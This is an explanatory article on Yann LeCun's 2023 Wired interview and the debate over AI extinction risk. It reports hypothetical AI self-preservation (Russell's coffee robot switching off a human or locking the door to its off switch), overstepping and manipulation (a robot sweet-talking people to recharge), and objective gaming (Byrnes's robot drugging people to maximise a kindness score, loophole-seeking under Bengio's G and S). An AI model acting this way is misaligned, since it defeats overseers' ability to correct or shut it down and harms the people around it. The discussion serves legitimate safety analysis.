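# Yann LeCun's 2023 Wired interview "How Not to Be Stupid About AI" and the dispute over AI risk

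## The interview and the dispute it entered

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. On December 22, 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, Wired published Steven Levy's interview with him, "How Not to Be Stupid About AI". In it, LeCun dismissed the fear that AI could end humanity, defended the open release of AI models and opposed the regulation of AI research. Hinton and Bengio had spent much of that year warning that AI might threaten human survival.

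Their disagreement is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of those people have broader worries about AI. Mass unemployment or a flood of false information, for example, could do great harm without being existential, because humanity could still recover.

### LeCun's career

All three men made their names in deep learning, which uses neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple units. The connections between these units adjust with each example until the network gives good answers. LeCun began working on deep learning when most of the field thought it impractical. According to *The rise of Yann LeCun*, a Fortune profile by Smith (2025), his 1987 dissertation proposed an early form of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and how to correct it.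 He spent the following year as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto, then went to Bell Labs in 1988, where, as GeekWire noted, he also worked with Bengio.

At Bell Labs he developed the convolutional neural network, a design that checks every part of an image for the same small visual patterns. It read handwritten digits well enough that the equipment maker NCR put it into bank machines in the mid-1990s. At one point those machines processed 10% to 20% of all checks in the United States. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that phone cameras, medical scans and driver-assistance systems still rely on the design. The Turing citation, reproduced in *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (ACM SIGAI, 2019), credits the three with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing".

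LeCun has taught at New York University since 2003. He joined Facebook in December 2013 as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, and held that post for five years before becoming chief AI scientist.

LeCun's record is a good reason to take seriously his views on how AI systems work and where they fall short. But it can't settle the dispute over AI risk, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for the same body of work, came to the opposite conclusion.

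### The argument in 2023

The sudden success of large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, prompted the public argument. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which runs on an LLM, at the end of 2022. In March 2023 some 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Hinton resigned from Google that spring to speak openly about the risks. According to TechSpot, he was worried in the short term about fake information online, and in the longer term about mass job losses and AI overtaking humans in other areas. Bengio said that seeing AI turn into a possible threat had left him feeling "lost".

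On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. IT Brew (2023) reported that LeCun did not sign. The *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta.

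Two weeks later, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that AI posed a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". People continued to quote the phrase for years. By Taylor's account, he also said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, a concession that got less attention. He thought this was many years off and trusted experts to keep such machines safe. So he and Hinton agreed that machines could surpass human intelligence, but differed over how soon that would happen and what the machines would then do. LeCun also said in Paris that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a mistake, a day before members of the European Parliament approved draft rules for AI.

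That same week, a survey at the Yale CEO Summit found that 42% of 119 chief executives believed AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, while the other 58% said this could never happen and they were not worried. A poll at an invitation-only event is poor evidence about AI, but it does suggest how widely the question had spread by mid-2023.

Meta took a different commercial course from its rivals. An LLM's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their leading models private and let customers reach the models only through an online interface. The TIME journalist Billy Perrigo, writing in his newsletter in early 2024 after interviewing LeCun, explained that this allows people to use a model but not to change its inner workings in any meaningful way. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, one whose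 weights anyone can download, run and modify. It was free for research and commercial use. Meta and most of the press called it open source, although Fast Company Middle East noted that purists objected to the label because Meta kept the training data private.

LeCun described his part in that decision in 2026, when he spoke with Levy again, on stage at the VivaTech conference in Paris. He said Meta's leaders had debated the release every week, with him and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, arguing hard in favour, until Mark Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." This is LeCun's own account, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* relayed it, but it fits what he was saying in public in 2023. On December 5 of that year, Meta joined IBM in an alliance to promote open AI development. The Wired interview came out seventeen days later, so LeCun was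 speaking for a policy his employer had just committed to.

### What LeCun told Wired

The interview's words, here and in later sections, come from press reports of it. Most of what follows is from TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. LeCun made six main claims:

- People are "exploiting the fear about the technology", and this could scare the public away from it.
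- Human-level AI is not near. The usual name for it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), doesn't even have a clear definition, because human intelligence is not one thing.
- Machines will eventually be smarter than people but will not want to dominate them, since they will lack human drives.
- Engineers can build guardrails, or limits that prevent harmful actions, into the objectives that a system pursues. LeCun calls this design "objective-driven AI".
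- Governments should not regulate AI research and development. Where industries such as pharmaceuticals use AI, the strict rules they already have will apply.
- AI will come to sit between people and much of their digital lives, so "a small number of companies on the West Coast of the US" should not control it.

A reader could accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone could agree that human-level AI is far away and still want governments to watch the research, or could reject everything LeCun says about machine motives and still dislike the thought of three or four firms running everyone's AI assistant. But the claims partly depend on each other, because the case against regulating research is much stronger if the guardrails work. In 2023 the guardrails belonged to a design that nobody had yet built at anything like human level. LeCun told TIME that year that researchers did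 not "even have a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet".

### The first coverage

TechRadar summarized the interview in four points: openness is good, regulation is probably the wrong answer, AGI isn't near, and people should want AI that is smarter than they are. The article was mostly friendly. It agreed with LeCun that AGI is hard to define and particularly liked his argument for openness, but noted that, awkwardly for that argument, Meta is itself a big West Coast company. TechRadar guessed that LeCun's real target was OpenAI, which began as an open nonprofit but by then took large sums from Microsoft and, in LeCun's telling, no longer shared its research. The guess is plausible but only partly resolves the problem. Releasing a model's weights does spread control, because other people can then run and alter their copies without Meta's help, but Meta alone decides whether to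 release another model.

Business Insider focused on one passage, about whether criminals or terrorists could use open models for their own purposes. LeCun thought they could not, because they would need money, talent and "2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect" (GPUs are the chips used to train and run most large AI models). He added that "not even China does, because there's an embargo", referring to US limits on chip exports. Business Insider took him to mean that wealthy states could not find a way to control open-source AI either. The sentence reads more naturally as a claim about who has the hardware, since it comes right after a remark about chips.

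Neither article tested the claims. TechRadar presented the dispute as a clash between two famous men, LeCun and Hinton, and answered "Maybe" to the question of whether the interview was reassuring. Business Insider reported the figure of 2,000 chips without addressing what a malicious group would need them for, although misusing a model that is already free to download is quite different from training a new one.

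### LeCun's interests, then and now

In 2023 LeCun was a senior employee of Meta, which benefited from the openness he was defending. Perrigo credited that openness with helping Meta's share price reach record highs, attracting AI talent and putting pressure on its rivals' businesses. "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent", LeCun said in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, adding that the job also let him see how the company really made its decisions.

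LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. That year, Llama 4 had disappointed, Zuckerberg had begun to prioritise releasing LLM products quickly, and a reorganisation had LeCun reporting to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of the data-labelling firm Scale AI. LeCun later said that FAIR had been drawn into short-term work and that there was talk of restricting what its researchers could publish.

LeCun is executive chairman of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which develops world models. These are internal models of a system's surroundings that let it predict the effects of its actions. Smith's *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (2025) reported that Meta planned to partner with the company but not to invest in it. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup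 Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's value at $3.5 billion before the new money and listed Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the backers. Stanciuc's *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (2026) reported that in August 2026 LeCun also joined 224 Ventures, a fund that invests in young AI companies and has more than $100 million under management.

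The new interest is more closely tied to the Wired arguments than the old one was. AMI Labs describes its systems as "controllable and safe" and says that they will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun proposed nearly the same design to Levy in 2023 as the answer to fears about AI. It was a research proposal then, but he now has investors who need it to work.

If someone would profit from making a claim whether or not it was true, their making it is weak evidence for it. This is a reason to discount claims that readers have to take on trust, but not arguments whose premises they can check. Whether a terrorist group needs 2,000 GPUs depends on hardware and software, not on who pays LeCun's salary. But outsiders have only his word for his assurance to TIME that the motives people suspect at Meta "are not the ones I'm seeing."

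LeCun's views have mostly not changed with his commercial interests. In 2023 he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to intelligent machines, an inconvenient view for Meta's chief AI scientist when the company was investing heavily in them. He says much the same now that it helps to sell AMI Labs, but he held the view before he had the company. His position on extinction hasn't changed either. He told Fortune in the autumn of 2026 that he wasn't worried "at all", and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, described him as the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. His opposition to regulating research is harder to separate from his interests, since light regulation would have suited Meta and would also suit AMI Labs.

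LeCun also questions his opponents' motives. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and at VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Some signatories of the extinction statement do run companies that sell access to closed models and might gain from rules against open ones, so their claims need checking for the same reason his do. The charge doesn't fit Hinton well, because he gave up his job at Google to speak about the risks.

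## Why LeCun thinks AI will not threaten humanity

LeCun gave his reasons most fully in two conversations soon after the Wired interview, one with TIME on January 26, 2024, and one with the podcaster Lex Fridman that March. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* has the more detailed version. Put together, they give an argument with four premises:

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy.
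2. People set the goals of AI systems. They have no reason to build in a goal of domination and plenty of reason to build in obedience.
3. AI will approach human abilities gradually, by way of systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot, so engineers will have time to correct its guardrails.
4. Many groups will build AI, so if one system goes wrong, others can stop it.

LeCun concludes that AI will not take over the world or kill everyone. His first two premises are about the goals machines will have, and the other two are about what happens when something goes wrong. He needs both pairs because a machine with harmless goals could still do terrible damage by mistake. The fourth premise matters most to the dispute over open models.

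### The wish to dominate

LeCun supports the first premise with examples from people and animals. He told TIME that many brilliant people, himself included, have no desire to be anyone's boss. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves seek status because they live in groups where rank matters. Orangutans are not social in this way and do not seek status, although LeCun thinks they are "as smart as we are, almost".

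These examples show that a mind can be intelligent without wanting power, but it is less clear whether such a mind would be safe to live alongside. When Perrigo, the TIME interviewer, remarked that humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not, LeCun relied instead on the second premise, that machines will have only the goals people give them.

LeCun told Fridman that some people think smarter machines would eliminate humans, if not on purpose then "simply because they don't care about us". He called this preposterous, chiefly because he thinks machines won't be a species in competition with humans and won't have the desire to dominate. But an indifferent machine could harm humans without that desire, just as people who clear a forest for farmland harm the orangutans in it because they want the land. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, machines could have a similar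 motive, since many different goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown.

The second premise is plausible for ordinary companies. As LeCun said of a machine built to dominate, "Nobody would buy it anyway." The premise is weaker for a developer who wants power, and in that case LeCun relies on other people's AI to defeat the developer's. The premise also depends on developers being able to give a system the goals they intend. LeCun doesn't claim they can do this with today's models. He told Fridman that when people object that LLMs are not controllable, "they're right", and his confidence is based on a different design.

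### Objective-driven AI

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out that design in a position paper. It resembles model-predictive control, a method that engineers have used to plan rocket trajectories since the early 1960s. The main difference is that the system learns its world model from observation, where a rocket engineer would write down equations. When it has time to deliberate, it works like this:

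1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s[0].
2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that each action would lead to: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
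6. The system carries out only the first action or first few, then looks at the world again and makes a new plan.
7. A memory stores the states and their costs for later learning.

The guardrails belong in the cost module, which has two parts. The "critic" learns to estimate future costs. The "intrinsic cost" is fixed by design to prevent what LeCun called "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". It would penalise violations of hard-coded limits on behaviour, among other things, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022).

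Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup while a child plays on the floor. The direct route takes 2 units of time and energy, and the detour takes 5. If the world model predicts that the direct route would hit the child, and the guardrail adds 1,000 for hitting a person, the totals are 1,002 and 5. The robot takes the detour, although nobody programmed it to. But the guardrail depends on the world model's predictions. If the model doesn't predict that the child will crawl into the way, the guardrail adds nothing, the totals are 2 and 5, and the robot takes the direct route.

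This is still an advantage over an LLM. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in that loop makes it predict what its answer will cause or check the result against a fixed limit. Developers instead train it further on examples of good answers. LeCun told Fridman that this might cover 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are practically endless, and a string of random characters can make the model fail. An objective-driven system would apply its limits while planning, even in new situations.

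Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, also contrasted the design with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A planner can predict the harm from driving off a cliff without trying it.

The 2022 paper leaves several gaps that matter for safety:

- Its costs are a weighted sum, so a guardrail is a price. It rules an action out only if the price is too high for any benefit to outweigh.
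- For practised skills, the system has a faster mode that picks actions without consulting the world model or the cost module. Guardrails affect this mode only through what it has learned from earlier planning.
- A "configurator" module is supposed to break tasks into subgoals, but LeCun called it the "most mysterious" part and left open how it would learn to do this. A harmless goal can have a harmful subgoal.
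- LeCun suggested building in costs for damage and low energy reserves, and perhaps a drive to have visible effects on the world. None of these is a wish to dominate, but a robot that avoids damage and keeps its battery full already has a mild form of self-preservation.

The largest gap is that nobody has built the full system, and its world model is the hardest part. An LLM can list a probability for every possible next token, but no one knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun said his laboratory had tried for about ten years to predict video in full detail and had failed. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), hides part of a video and predicts an abstract summary of the whole, leaving out details like the texture of a carpet. For planning, the predictor also needs to know the action, such as a 10-degree turn of a steering wheel.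 By March 2024 an early version could recognise actions in videos, and preliminary results suggested that it could spot physically impossible events, but these abilities are far short of predicting whether a plan will harm someone.

### The jet-engine analogy

LeCun told Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof of safety, and that systems would sometimes do unexpected things because a guardrail was wrong, which engineers would then correct. He compared this to the turbojet, which he said engineers refined for decades, without discovering a general principle that made it safe, until an airliner could cross an ocean on two of them. He argues that "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet", so AI safety needs no separate programme.

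The analogy works if people notice AI failures, as they do engine failures, and the engineers survive to fix the next model. That is why LeCun insists that human-level AI is "not going to be an event". If early systems are only as capable as a cat, their failures should be survivable.

But gradual progress can be fast, and it gives engineers little protection if each generation of systems arrives before they understand the faults of the last. LeCun expected progress to be slow. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take at least a decade "and probably much more".

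LeCun's argument that AI will advance gradually also addresses only the fear of a sudden takeoff. He had written on Twitter that people worried about AI risk only because of the myth of such a takeoff. Wright (2024), in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, replied that many people worry about engineered pandemics or a financial collapse, neither of which requires a sudden jump to superintelligence.

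LeCun was still using the comparison in October 2026, when he said at an event in Seoul that developing AI was safer than building jets, provided that people set suitable safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in the Korean news site iNews24). That condition is a change of emphasis, since he had told Fridman that AI needed no "specific provisions" to make it safe.

### What LLMs lack

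LeCun expects slow progress because he thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach. He told Fridman that LLMs have at most primitive forms of four abilities essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. His favourite argument for this is a calculation about data.

An LLM of early 2024 learned from about 10 trillion tokens of text. At two bytes each, that is 2×10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second:

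20,000,000 bytes × 3,600 seconds × 16,000 hours ≈ 1.15×10^15 bytes

The child has therefore taken in about 58 times as much data as the LLM, or 50 times as much using LeCun's rounded figures. TIME's transcript gives 16,000 hours but then multiplies by 60,000. That must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours, and using 60,000 would make the total nearly four times as large.

The comparison doesn't show that the child knows more, although the arithmetic is correct. Wright pointed out that a spoken sentence takes far more bytes than the same sentence in writing but carries no more knowledge. Language compresses what people learned from huge amounts of experience, sometimes over generations, so its small size is part of its value. Wright acknowledged that the comparison made more sense in context, because a machine may learn some things from video that it cannot learn from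 text.

LeCun partly accepted the point about compression when Fridman raised it, but replied that compressed data has fewer repeated patterns for a machine to learn from. His argument about common sense is better than the byte count. People rarely write down what everyone learned as a baby, so much of common sense may be missing from text altogether. If so, systems that learn mainly from text should fail at tasks that depend on common sense.

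His other argument is that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that the answer is still on course after *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. LeCun admitted that independence was "a very strong assumption".

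### The record since 2024

In his TIME interview, LeCun also said that LLMs "can't invent new things" and would roughly repeat what they had learned from public data. Results in mathematics have since disproved this as a general claim. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the main results of 2026: AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and hundreds more solutions followed in October.

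On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a computer-checkable proof language. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. Nobody could have copied it from public data, because no earlier proof existed.

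The result also shows why the argument about errors is wrong. Errors don't have to accumulate, because Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow, and a person or an AI system can then find and repair the mistake. If each line instead had even a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected mistake, the chance that all 17 million lines were sound would be about one in 24 million.

Critics of the proof have raised fair points, but these do little to support LeCun's original claim because they don't make the result less new. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding, which this one does not. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge himself suspects most of the proof is unnecessary.

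Marcus (2026) stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. This fits LeCun's picture of the future rather well. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compared scientists to doctoral advisers and AI systems to their students, and said that people "will still be their boss". The case also supports his view that human-level AI has not arrived, though a system that needs an expert's guidance can still produce something new.

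LeCun had already narrowed his claim six weeks before the Riemann proof, when he said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He explained to James Manyika, a Google executive, that these fields are exceptions because a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own attempts and learn from them. In most other fields, a person has to judge the answer. Understanding the physical world is a different problem, and successes in mathematics are weak evidence about AI's ability to solve it.

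He also says that systems which generate many candidates and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". This is partly fair, because he told Fridman in 2024 that reasoning systems were coming. But he expected their blueprint to be "extremely different" from that of LLMs, and Claude is an LLM with more training and tools added. If an LLM stops counting as one once it learns to reason, nobody can test the claim that LLMs cannot reason.

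### Limited systems can be dangerous

Even if LeCun is right that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. That would follow only if a catastrophe required human-level intelligence, and the exception he makes for software counts against this. Software runs banks, hospitals and power grids, so a system that was inventive only with software could still do great harm.

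LeCun has made a similar point himself. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that almost none of the AI agents then being built could predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous". He also called the industry's faith in LLMs "complete BS". If he is right that most agents can't predict what their actions will do, people have more reason to worry about the agents they are using now.

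In Seoul he was more reassuring, and said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. This is compatible with his 2024 statement that LLMs are not controllable, because fine-tuning can prevent many bad answers without guaranteeing that it will prevent them all. But fine-tuning is a much weaker protection than the one he says future systems should have.

If the limits of LLMs are real, they delay the point at which machines surpass people. But LeCun is trying to remove those limits at AMI Labs, and if he succeeds, the case for safety will depend almost entirely on the guardrails.

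### Who took up the arguments

Beyond the first press coverage, the Wired interview seems to have had little influence on the debate about extinction. LeCun's broader views spread further. CoinGeek, a blockchain news site, repeated his argument about domination from a Financial Times interview. Wright judged him more influential on open-source AI than almost any other advocate, and complained that nearly everyone in Congress seemed to share his nonchalance. The complaint about Congress is evidence of agreement at most, since politicians could have reached the same view without LeCun.

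LeCun still makes these arguments more often than anyone else. In Seoul he used them against calls to slow AI development, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned that AI might escape control. He also says that the warnings do harm. Fortune (2026) quoted him in May as saying that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. Such harm is a reason to speak carefully about the risk, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

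Researchers have treated his case as a model of the optimistic position. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used LLMs to extract the premises behind opinions voiced on Fridman's podcast, and had people check a sample. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

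## How researchers worried about catastrophe answer him

LeCun's best-known critics argue that a machine could be dangerous even without inheriting a human wish to dominate. LeCun had heard this argument well before the Wired interview.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". When LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, several well-known researchers argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the exchange. One commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that the people most worried about AI don't rely on such a drive. In his example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would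 resist shutdown because it can't make money while it is off.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offered a smaller case. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the chance of shutdown is 1%, and pressing the button costs nothing:

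- If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
- If it presses the button, it can expect 1 × 1 = 1.

So the robot presses the button, and would do so for any chance of shutdown above zero. Russell stressed that the example involves no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

LeCun had five answers:

1. The robot's interest in staying on disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
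2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
3. Competent engineers would keep a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine behaved badly.
4. Even a very intelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

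Their strongest answer is about safeguards. If engineers subtract 1,000 for harming a person, pressing the button is worth −999 and the robot leaves it alone. Suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door, for a penalty of 0.001, so that nobody can reach its off switch. Locking the door is worth 0.999, which still beats 0.99. Zador had suggested something similar as a reason not to fear murderous robots, since an all-powerful one could put a forcefield around its switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that this "is also one of the things we are trying to avoid". The penalty rules out one way of preventing shutdown, but the robot still has a reason to look for others.

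LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is correct for a single cup. It doesn't help with Olds's stock trader, whose job never ends.

Zador raised a better objection, that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button brings a 5% chance that other people stop the robot, pressing is worth 0.95 and the robot does better to leave the human alone. That risk protects people for as long as they can retaliate. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argued that bargains between two parties hold only when neither can be confident of defeating the other. That condition might not hold between humans and a machine much smarter than they are.

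A later critique, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, faulted the debaters for never reaching the useful question of how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy. The criticism seems fair. Russell showed that seeking power can be the best strategy, and Zador thought the circumstances that make it so would almost never arise, but neither offered a way to estimate how often they would.

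LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and again cited orangutans. But an orangutan may have little to gain from ruling other orangutans. In the planner LeCun proposed three years later, a subgoal matters in proportion to how much it lowers the total cost.

### Writing a safe objective

LeCun's case therefore depends on the safeguards, which his 2022 design places in the "intrinsic cost", the fixed module that scores how bad a situation is. Steven Byrnes argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to put in this module. He works full time on this problem and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about future AI, so his criticism doesn't depend on LLMs being the way forward.

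Byrnes argued that the penalties for damage and low energy and the curiosity drive that LeCun suggested would each give a machine a reason to seek control. If a machine is penalized for low batteries and people might refuse to recharge it, it can reduce its expected penalty by sweet-talking them or by arranging to recharge without asking. Removing these penalties would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from changing its goal. The machine may therefore have a reason to prevent people from adding new terms to its objective later, as LeCun plans to do.

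LeCun also suggested drives for kindness. The machine might find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. His paper didn't explain how to compute any of this, so Byrnes guessed at a method:

1. Engineers record what the robot sees and hears.
2. People rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it and whether they are in pain.
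3. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings, with pain counting against the robot.
4. The engineers freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

Byrnes then imagined a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on drips of morphine and heroin, so delirious that they thank it again and again. The robot could get the top score for kindness, because the people around it are happy, praise it and feel no pain.

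Byrnes saw no strong reason to believe the robot wouldn't do something like this, though he did not say it certainly would. A planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If the network assigns too low a cost to some strange situation, the search will tend to find it, and the more options the machine has, the more such mistakes there are to find. The critic, which estimates future costs, has the same weakness.

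Byrnes was criticising a method he had pieced together from a few phrases, and LeCun may have had a better one in mind. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed changes to the architecture that might fix the problems. Byrnes thinks kindness must be possible in principle, because most human brains are capable of it, but he objected to treating it as a detail for later. He wrote that if someone planned to engineer a new intelligent species and had only a few vague sentences on how to make it care about people, the rest of the project ought to stop until they had worked that out.

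Engineers could write the rule by hand instead of using the rating network, but a planner can obey a hand-written rule and still do harm. The household robot's detour adds 5 units, and hitting a person adds a 1,000-unit penalty. Suppose the robot could also lock the child in the bathroom and then take the direct route, for a total of 3. That plan hits nobody, so the guardrail adds no penalty, and the robot chooses it because it has the lowest total. The engineers can add a penalty for locking children up, but the robot will then choose the plan with the lowest total among those they have not thought to penalize.

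Bengio described the general problem in his essay. People give an AI a goal, G, and an approximate description of what is unacceptable, S. If G is easy to achieve under every reasonable reading of S, no problem arises. If it is hard, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find readings that fit the wording of S but not its intent, as corporate lawyers do with the law. Governments can amend a law when companies find a loophole, but Bengio doubted that people would get many chances to close loopholes found by a system smarter than the best legal team.

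LeCun thinks patching bad objectives will work for machines, as it has for humans. In the 2019 debate he said that societies correct them through education and law, and that machines will be easier to correct because engineers can "physically modify their firmware". In a 2023 conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, he argued more broadly that people smart enough to build superintelligent systems were very unlikely to be "not smart enough to design good objectives" (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*).

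This argument is less convincing because, with deep learning, knowing how to build a system is not the same as knowing how to specify its goals. Bengio pointed out that engineers design how a system learns but do not directly design what it will do. They can therefore build a very capable system without being able to tell what its goals are.

LeCun's own proposals also conflict on whether people should be able to change a machine's objectives. In 2019 he said it was essential that they could do so quickly. In the 2022 paper, he wrote that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable", so that neither learning nor external modification could change it. If a fixed guardrail has a loophole, nobody can patch it in a running machine. The design partly addresses this problem, since people could still train the critic and the configurator can adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks. Engineers could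 presumably also correct the next machine.

LeCun also suggested having equally powerful AI systems set the objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces, say, images and another, the discriminator, judges whether they are real. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a judge that never changes does not work. The frozen network in Byrnes's example is one such unchanging judge.

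### Who would build an unsafe system

In the spring of 2023, LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. LeCun said that societies already use corporate law to control corporations, which are more capable than any person. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations were much of a precedent. He wrote that humans "scale very poorly" and that he wasn't sure all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension of brilliance. A company with thousands of employees can do thousands of jobs at once, but it may be no better at finding a loophole than its best lawyer.

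The record of controlling corporations is not very reassuring either, though LeCun offers corporate law as a model for controlling AI. Russell argued in 2019 that fossil-fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades earlier and "outwitted the rest of the human race". LeCun himself had made a large concession by admitting that the correction of corporations and governments "occasionally fails" and calling this a more immediate existential threat than AI.

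LeCun also said in 2023 that until someone had a half-credible design, people were "discussing the sex of angels". He thought the worst outcome was that researchers would fail to make such systems safe, and then "we won't deploy them". That would be the worst outcome only if every developer recognised an unsafe system before releasing it and decided not to release it, and if the system did no harm before release.

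Bengio's essay gives several reasons why some developers might not hold back. Companies prefer safe products when safety is profitable, but fossil-fuel producers and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, put profit ahead of the public. Uncertainty about AI makes it easy for developers to convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution. Bengio also worried that, even if nearly everyone else is sensible, a small minority who value intelligence over humanity might deliberately give an AI a goal of self-preservation.

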